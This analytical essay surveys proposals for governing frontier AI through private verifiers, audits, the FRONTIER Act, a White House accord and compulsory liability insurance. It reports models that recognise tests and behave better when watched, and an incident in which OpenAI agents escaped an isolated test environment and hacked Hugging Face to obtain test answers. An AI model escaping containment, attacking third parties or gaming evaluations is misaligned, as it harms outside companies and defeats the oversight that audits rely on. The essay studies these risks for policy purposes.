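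Suppose a government will accept one serious crash for every ten million miles that driverless lorries travel. One private regulator might require extra sensors, while another might keep its clients' lorries off the road in fog. A haulage company can choose the cheaper one, but a regulator whose clients crash too often loses its licence. Private regulators would therefore compete on cost and method but not, according to the paper, on how far they achieve public goals.

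Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Henry Hiller made a similar case for private boiler inspectors in 1869, warning that government inspection would hold back improvements. Hadfield and Clark write in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that they do not expect the model to work everywhere.

According to Weil, the policy researcher Dean Ball calls his own version "private governance" and compares it to how governments supervise banks. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Fathom was one of Ball's three affiliations when he wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

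### What a pass would earn

California considered a bill, SB 813, that would have given developers a shield against lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom backed the bill, but it failed in this year's session. Connecticut passed a milder law in the spring of 2026, creating a pilot lasting several years in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

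The table sets these beside the federal FRONTIER Act and a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies.

| Scheme | Who approves the verifier | Who hires it | What a good result earns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | State attorney general | The developer | A shield against lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | State consumer-protection department | The developer | Some help in court | Enacted in 2026 |
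| FRONTIER Act | U.S. Commerce Department | The developer | No legal protection | In committee in September 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nobody | The developer | No stated reward | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

A complete liability shield gives a developer a reason to do only what its certifier requires. Suppose a $2 million safeguard that the certifier does not require would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A developer that expects to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard, but one with a complete shield saves nothing by buying it. Weil makes this objection to SB 813. A shield also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to a developer with safety problems to hide.

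Connecticut's approach is closer to the way American judges treat the UL mark, as evidence but not proof.

### Inside the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these schemes. It would apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would treat the biggest companies more strictly.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety policy and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed that policy. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the policy, the company's management and its safeguards were good enough.

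A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier draft gave the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office. The industry objected to that draft's audit provisions.

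The IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to the developer's systems. If the developer restricted what the IVO could see in any important way, the IVO would have to say so in its report. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's model is too easy for outsiders to steal. The developer would have until 15 March to explain what it planned to do. The IVO would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Boiler owners in Manchester, by contrast, could ignore the inspector's report.

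But under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer could apparently still reject the IVO's advice. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding records or misrepresenting its response. The bill does not list failing to fix the fault as an offence, although later regulations might add it.

The government's strongest power is to suspend a model's development or use in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order a suspension. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could owe penalties of $10 million a day.

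This resembles the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant. However, the bill does less about a developer that, like the Peach Bottom plant before it closed, is careless but not close to disaster.

The IVO itself would face little legal liability. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. It would not be liable for negligence, the ground on which French courts ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate women with PIP implants.

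Few firms would accept the work without this immunity, because one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But with it, the IVO risks only its licence and its reputation.

The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are also incomplete. It would bar a developer and its annual compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. For IVOs, the bill leaves such rules to the Under Secretary. It does not limit how long a developer can keep the same IVO or require an explanation when the developer changes to another. The Under Secretary would see from the next report that the IVO had changed, but might not learn if the developer had found the previous one too strict.

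The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If passed, it would stop states from imposing their own new audit requirements on frontier developers to prevent catastrophes. It is unclear whether that would affect a pilot like Connecticut's, in which a company seeks a certificate for the legal advantage.

### Auditors by the end of the year

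President Trump opposes federal legislation and has relied on promises from companies instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers advanced AI in general, despite its title (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside evaluators and have a board committee review the results.

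Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signing came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in.

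On 3 December, the companies set a deadline of 31 December for each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Those controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date.

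An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have any standards to audit against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

Desai says in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could review controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that audits companies for AIUC's certificate, so stricter rules on who may audit could bring the firm business. The criticism is still fair, and it applies to arrangements close to Schellman's own, since AIUC helps applicants fix their agents before it tests them.

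An auditor's findings would go to the company's internal team and board committee. The White House has not said that auditors could delay a model's release or would have to report their findings to the government. An honest auditor could still be useful, because directors may not know what their engineers are worried about. But unless the companies publish the audits, outsiders will have little basis for judging whether they were rigorous.

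Londono, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Its closest precedent here is probably Responsible Care, which added outside auditors late, with no measurable effect on pollution. The Accord at least includes auditors from the start. But researchers could test Responsible Care against figures for toxic releases, and no comparable data exist on the dangers of AI models.

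### How much an audit can establish

An audit might be a week of questioning a chatbot, months of work inside the company, or anything in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a particular audit deserves. The paper has 48 authors, including Ball and Weil, although most did not have to endorse everything in it. Some authors work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI audits, such as UL Solutions and AIUC.

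| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the result can support | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company | Limited conclusions, mainly about a particular system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| 2 | More confidential information and less of the company's word | A broader judgment of risks across the company | The goal for leading developers |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | Greater confidence than level 2 | No |
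| 4 | Enough access to detect serious deception | Confidence that the company has not misled the auditor in any important way | No |

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. At the first level, an auditor might question the model and read the developer's own test results. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the people who ran the tests and look for results the developer left out. At the fourth level, the auditor would have to be sure that the model on the test computer was the one customers use, and that no other version was running elsewhere.

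The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. This would close a gap like the one at the Britannia ironworks, where the boiler that exploded was not among those Marten's company inspected. A developer could similarly submit its public chatbot for testing while using a more powerful, less restricted model to write code on its own network. The FRONTIER Act would also require IVOs to consider internal use.

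Most outside assessments now rely on public information and products. Developers sometimes grant more access, usually through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Level 1 is described as the peak of current practice, so a typical assessment falls short of it. The Accord does not commit the companies to any level.

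The difference between the top and bottom levels matters because certifiers have often believed what clients told them. TÜV Rheinland relied on PIP's file about its implants, and Federal Pacific got UL's label through deceptive tests. According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out an AI audit that would rule out similar deception by a developer.

### Is there anything stable to certify?

A boiler inspector knew roughly what to look for. He could read the pressure on a gauge and measure the plates, and sound iron was usually still sound a month later. But an AI developer can change a model, its instructions or the tools it can use in a day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

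The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by requiring a new report within seven days after an IVO decides that an earlier finding is no longer valid. But the IVO first has to notice the change. If the length of tasks an agent can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimate, it will nearly triple between two six-monthly reports.

A language model may recognise from the questions that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. A boiler could not change its behaviour for an inspector, although a stoker might take the brick off the safety valve when he saw one coming.

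Even a large number of tests could be worth very little if a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 5,000 tests, but recognises 99 per cent of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 50 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. Passing those 50 rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 6 per cent. If it had recognised none of the 5,000, passing them all would have ruled out rates above about 0.06 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no information about its behaviour in ordinary use.

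The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require developers to report if a model deceived them to get round their controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. They would not have to report this if it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Auditors can partly avoid the problem by examining what a model does in actual use. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing systems, along with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Monitoring actual use resembles Hartford's surprise visits, but it can show only how the model has behaved in situations it has already encountered, which may not have included a good opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

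Auditors and verifiers also have no agreed standard for passing a developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

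Suppose a model would bring $500 million of benefits, and the worst accident would do $1 trillion of harm. If one IVO puts the chance of that accident at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model fails. If another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million and the model passes. Both estimates could be honest, and no existing test could settle the disagreement. A boiler code would probably not have worked if inspectors had disagreed this much about the strength of iron.

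The definition also adds everyone's benefits and risks together. A model worth $50 billion to its users could pass despite a 1 in 10 chance of doing $100 billion of harm to people who never used it, because the expected harm would be $10 billion. The people who might be harmed would probably want a different standard.

Auditors can still check whether a developer restricts who can copy its model, runs the tests that its safety policy promises, and gives its safety staff the authority to delay a release. These practices change more slowly than the models do. But a company can have good procedures and still sell an unsafe product, as PIP did.

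The first boiler inspectors also had no settled code. The German associations agreed on rules for boiler materials only in 1881, fifteen years after the Mannheim society began, and ASME's code came sixty years after the Manchester association. Inspectors learned what to look for partly by examining boilers that had burst. AI auditors could start the same way, by making narrow checks and studying failures. But they would have much less time to learn, and some of the failures could be far larger than a boiler explosion.

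For now, an auditor can certify some facts about a developer for a limited period and report that a particular version of a model passed particular tests. Nobody knows how to certify that a frontier model is safe in the way an inspector could certify that a boiler was safe at a given pressure.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Who chooses the verifier matters more when the standard is uncertain. Weil argues that if developers select and pay IVOs, competition will make the IVOs lenient, as it did credit-rating agencies. Even if every IVO were honest, a developer could choose the one that believed the chance of a catastrophe was only 1 in 100,000.

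IVOs would also have very few customers, because only a handful of companies are likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for needing one. If six developers divided their business equally among three IVOs, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income, whereas the Bavarian boiler association could offend any one of its members without putting much of its income at risk.

Defenders of the model answer that the government can take away the licence of an IVO that is too lenient. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, this threat prevents private regulators from competing to be the least demanding. The threat would probably work for driverless lorries, because officials could count the crashes.

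A government that waited for AI catastrophes to judge IVOs would learn much more slowly. Suppose the clients of a strict IVO have a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a 1 in 50 chance. After five years, the strict IVO has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90 per cent chance. The government would usually see no difference between their records, and would see one only after a catastrophe.

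The FRONTIER Act therefore gives other grounds for withdrawing a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that departed seriously from its approved methods, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to record in writing any faults it finds.

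Weil replies that to judge whether an IVO had been too lenient, a government would need the same expertise it lacked in the first place, and that with such experts it could inspect the developers itself. This overstates the difficulty, because checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of auditors' measurements and changing how the auditors were chosen and paid made their reports much more truthful.

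But the engineers in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with the same kind of instrument and compare the results. A second reviewer of a frontier model could repeat its tests and check its records, but might have no better way than the first to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but would not require them. It would also let expert panels advise on licences.

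The government might also hesitate to use its power. If only three organisations had the staff and secure facilities to assess frontier models, closing one would leave its clients looking for a new IVO while the other two were busy. The threat would be more credible if the other IVOs had spare capacity. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on how many IVOs exist and whether they are independent.

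Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and people would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors, and could withdraw their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

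One such change would need only a modest amendment to the FRONTIER Act, under which large developers already pay a registration fee. The Under Secretary could collect the IVOs' fees in the same way and decide which IVO examined which developer, so an IVO would no longer lose a client by reporting problems. Developers might object that an assigned IVO did not understand their systems, and the choice would be narrow because so few organisations are qualified.

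A licensed verifier would still lose nothing if it passed a dangerous model through honest carelessness and kept its licence. Weil would therefore rather give the job to insurers, who would have to pay for at least part of the harm.

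## Proposals to make insurers answer for frontier AI

In July 2026 Weil published a plan that would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would judge how dangerous the developer's work was, a job that other reformers want to give to IVOs. It would then set a price, and pay claims if it had judged badly. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an outside firm, which would answer to a client with money at risk.

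The government would decide how much cover a developer needed and check that insurers could pay. Weil argues that neither task requires officials who understand AI. That is true of checking an insurer's finances, but officials would struggle to choose a sensible minimum level of cover without some idea of how much harm a developer could do.

Each policy would run for a year and cover all of a developer's operations. Premiums would change with the developer's activities, much as an employer pays for workers' compensation insurance on an estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year. A developer would need new terms if it began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), or found that a model could do more than the insurer had assumed. Insurers would charge more for systems they could not evaluate, so a developer could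 save money by letting them evaluate its systems. Weil would count it as a success if a developer had to change course because it could not afford the premium.

An insurer pays only what the law makes its client pay, so the plan also depends on when developers are liable. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argued earlier for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm its AI did even if the developer had been careful, as the owner of a pet tiger would. American law on developers' liability is far from settled. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few precedents on how careful AI companies must be, or on how to divide the blame between a model's developer and its users.

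### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout's plan, from December 2025, also makes insurance compulsory, but for fewer companies and much larger losses. Trout warns against requiring a wide range of AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each, for harms of every kind. Trout expects that insurers would readily sell this cover and compete for customers, but would do little research and wait to learn about the risks from claims. No single client would be worth inspecting closely. If the law let insurers exclude catastrophes, they would, and Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through their own captive insurers. The main benefit would be that ordinary business policies would finally state clearly whether they covered AI.

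Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more in insurance for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating and could not be a captive owned by one developer.

Nobody would sell this cover at present. Insurers told Trout that a few firms might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Trout wants to use that gap to push the developers into forming a mutual insurer. If they could not agree, the government would make insurance companies set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone. The developers would have good reason to prefer the mutual, because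 it would return any surplus to them.

AI developers could also lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear plants lend staff to INPO. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and another AIUC colleague add that a mutual could enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research.

| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Those that private insurers can afford to pay for | Named catastrophes |
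| Amount of cover | The government decides, according to circumstances | About $2 billion or more |
| Insurer | Competing companies | A mutual, or failing that a joint association |
| Main fault to correct | Developers could not pay for the worst harms | Developers race one another and neglect safety research |

The last row is a real disagreement. Trout estimates that $20 billion is about the most liability cover any company could buy, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a judgment of that size themselves, while smaller developers might go bankrupt. These estimates used the companies' 2025 finances. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

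Trout thinks competition does more damage. Research that prevents a rare disaster wins few customers, and rivals share the benefit. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout compares this to fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours, but only an insurer that covers the whole street gains from that added protection.

The question about Altman and Musk also casts doubt on whether premiums would influence developers. If $20 billion in cash would not change their decisions, a premium of $200 million probably would not either. The insurer would have to rely on refusing cover. A mandate would give it more power to do this than Hartford Steam Boiler had, because a developer refused cover could not lawfully continue, whereas the owner of a rejected boiler could often run it uninsured.

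### A trillion-dollar loss

Neither plan gives an insurer enough reason to prevent the worst disasters. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer has $50 billion to lose, and its insurer has agreed to pay up to $10 billion.

| | Most it can lose | Expected loss per year | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
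| The developer | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| The insurer | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

A safeguard that halved the risk for $100 million a year would be an excellent bargain for the public. But the developer and insurer together would gain only $30 million from it, so they would not pay for it.

Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in such a disaster than a paid auditor has. The plan would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments and answer for false ones, and would keep some public oversight. Weil also argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as guarding models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what they do, mostly reduce the extreme risks too. That seems right for those three precautions, but it is less convincing for research on controlling future models, which might prevent no claims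 this year.

According to Trout, Weil would prefer the insurer to pay only after the developer's own assets had run out. The developer would then have a strong reason to be careful, but it would also pay the whole cost of a $30 billion accident. The insurer would have no financial reason to study accidents of that size, although it could probably judge them better than it could judge a trillion-dollar disaster. In the July essay, Weil asks only that the developer keep paying part of the cost.

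### Spreading the loss further

In Lawfare, an online legal magazine, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that frontier developers be jointly liable for whatever the company responsible for a disaster cannot pay. This would put more money at stake. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer.

If six developers each had $50 billion to lose, they would have $300 billion at stake between them. Halving the risk would save them $150 million a year, so the $100 million safeguard would be worth buying. The developer that had to install it would still save only $25 million, so the other five would have to share the cost or pressure that developer to install it. In a summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman expects developers to take such steps, for example by agreeing to share tools that make models safer.

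The threat may not be believable, however, because after a catastrophe a government would have to bankrupt five companies that had done nothing wrong. It could cap their contributions, as the nuclear industry's scheme does, but a cap weakens the incentive. If each of the other five owed at most $5 billion, the group would have $75 billion at stake and would save only $37.5 million by halving the risk, so the safeguard would again cost more than it saved.

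A public backstop, in which the government pays for losses above a set amount, would help compensate victims. A free backstop would give developers no new reason to take care. If the government instead charged a fair price for covering the $700 billion that the six developers could not pay, the premium would be $700 million a year, and halving the risk would cut it by $350 million. Added to the developers' own $150 million, that saving would equal the full $500 million benefit to the public. But officials would have to estimate the risk to set the premium, and one reason for using insurers was to spare officials that task.

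Trout and colleagues call America's federal terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, while the country's nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus. They suggest that the government could demand better security from AI developers in return for a backstop, and could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models. The terrorism programme limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, but Weil points out that Congress could choose a different limit for AI.

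AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues see some use for these bonds but note that they are expensive, because investors must put up the whole sum in advance. The bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. Someone would still have to assess the developer before investors could price the bonds sensibly.

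Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the actual loss, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. This is another way to make developers take account of disasters they could never pay for. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion a year. Damages of $10 billion per near miss would cost the developer the same amount on average, and it could afford to pay them.

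Of these measures, only this one would make a developer with $50 billion bear the full expected harm. But if near misses were actually 1,000 times as common as the disaster, the right award would be $1 billion, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, record a disagreement about punitive damages, since limiting or banning them would make developers easier to insure.

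### The Hugging Face break-in as an insurance claim

An accident in July 2026 suggests how the two plans might work. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI (2026) says it had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. An independent review found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

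Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and secure its systems. The agents reached five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also used a few accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its latest models.

It is unclear which insurer, if any, would pay. Rosanes explains in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most cyber policies were written for human attackers, so Hugging Face's insurer might dispute a claim. OpenAI's liability insurer might argue over whether anyone was negligent. Neither company has disclosed a claim.

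California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants changes to the company's practices, the profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Those penalties would not repay Hugging Face for its investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

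As an invented example, suppose the break-in did $30 million of harm to others and a court held OpenAI liable. Under Weil's plan, OpenAI might pay the first $5 million and its insurer the remaining $25 million. The insurance required by Trout's mandate would probably pay nothing, because the break-in was not a catastrophe. A mutual insurer would still have had good reason to investigate, since its members would share the cost if the next escape were worse.

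It would be harder to decide whether OpenAI owed near-miss damages. OpenAI could argue that its agents had a narrow goal, getting the test answers, and were nowhere near causing a catastrophe. The other side could reply that OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents skilled at hacking, and that the damage stayed small only because of the target they chose.

According to Xinhua, OpenAI is now building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. An insurer could have asked for much of this beforehand. It might also have required someone to watch the test who had the authority to stop it. Banning such tests would have been a mistake, because without them nobody would know how dangerous the models were.

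An insurer would have had warnings to act on. In May, the research organisation METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by AI agents from all the major developers, including escapes from test environments. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public. An insurer with the right to see every incident report would have known more than the public did.

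The insurer would also have needed to know about the test. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a policy that required a new assessment only before a public launch would not have triggered one. Weil's triggers are better because they include new training runs and unexpected capabilities, but a dangerous experiment on an existing model is neither of these.

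### Pricing without past claims

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and nobody has yet made a claim for an AI catastrophe. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and priced nuclear reactors before one had melted down. In Weil's view, insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can charge more when there is little evidence.

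That shows that insurers can sell the cover, at least with some government help, but not that they would charge careful developers less than careless ones. Trout and colleagues concede in their article on AI security that insurers who cannot model a technology's risks accurately cannot effectively encourage good behaviour. Competition would not quickly correct a bad price either, because an insurer that charged far too little could, like a lenient IVO, go many years without a disaster.

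Trout reviewed how insurers had priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they had thought about, even ones they could not measure, and very badly with those they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI catastrophe now belongs partly in the first group, because experts have described several ways it might happen.

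Trout also replies that even a crude premium based on a developer's size would discourage reckless expansion, and that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much risk it removes. The second reply is stronger, and it fits the boiler insurers, who knew that a corroded plate was dangerous. AI insurers have that kind of knowledge about containment and security, but much less about how a model far more capable than today's might behave.

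### Six customers and one disaster

Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's models may also exist in the others' and lead to several large claims at once.

Policy limits keep linked losses from bankrupting a well-funded insurer. An insurer that covers six developers for $2 billion each can owe at most $12 billion in a year. But a new mutual would take time to build up that much. If each of the six members paid $100 million a year, one full claim would use up more than three years of their combined premiums. Trout and colleagues would bring in outside insurers and reinsurers, though they do not expect them to supply most of the money.

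The mutual could also ask its members for more money, but they might struggle to pay after a serious AI disaster, which might cause customers and investors to desert all six at once. Trout and colleagues warn that a sudden loss of confidence in AI could damage even insurers that cover no AI, through their investments. The reply to the problem of linked losses therefore works for moderate disasters, but needs a public backstop for large ones.

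Trout treats the small number of customers as an advantage, and it does seem to have helped INPO. A single insurer also prevents developers from seeking out the insurer least worried about catastrophes, which they could still do under Weil's plan.

But the members of a mutual own it, so six developers might agree on standards that suited them all or that kept out a seventh. Trout identifies a related danger with any monopoly insurer. If courts judge negligence by comparing a company with its competitors, the insurer can keep claims down by making sure every client meets the usual standard, and it loses money if research raises that standard. Strict liability would remove this incentive, so Trout's plan probably needs it as much as Weil's does. A mutual might also be reluctant to shut down one of its owners. INPO had no power to shut down a plant, and Peach Bottom changed course only after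 the regulator closed it.

### Lobbying and public rules

Insurers could also reduce their claims by lobbying for weaker liability laws. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These points are somewhat reassuring about ordinary insurers, although British boiler insurers did help to defeat a safety bill in 1869. They are much less reassuring about a mutual, whose owners would include some of the world's richest companies and would benefit from weaker laws both as defendants and as insurers.

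The last objection is that private insurance might replace public rules. In another Lawfare article, from 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law had an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI. If forced to choose between the two, they would probably prefer regulation.

Trout answers that the two can support each other. The threat of government action discourages private regulators from being lax, and insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. The private fire and building codes that American states and towns turned into law support this view. In Britain, however, private boiler inspection almost certainly delayed government action.

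Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks favour existing liability law over new rules because they think it would work better. Insurance could easily become another argument against new rules. Weil would avoid this by adding the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act and leaving in place the government's power to suspend a dangerous model.
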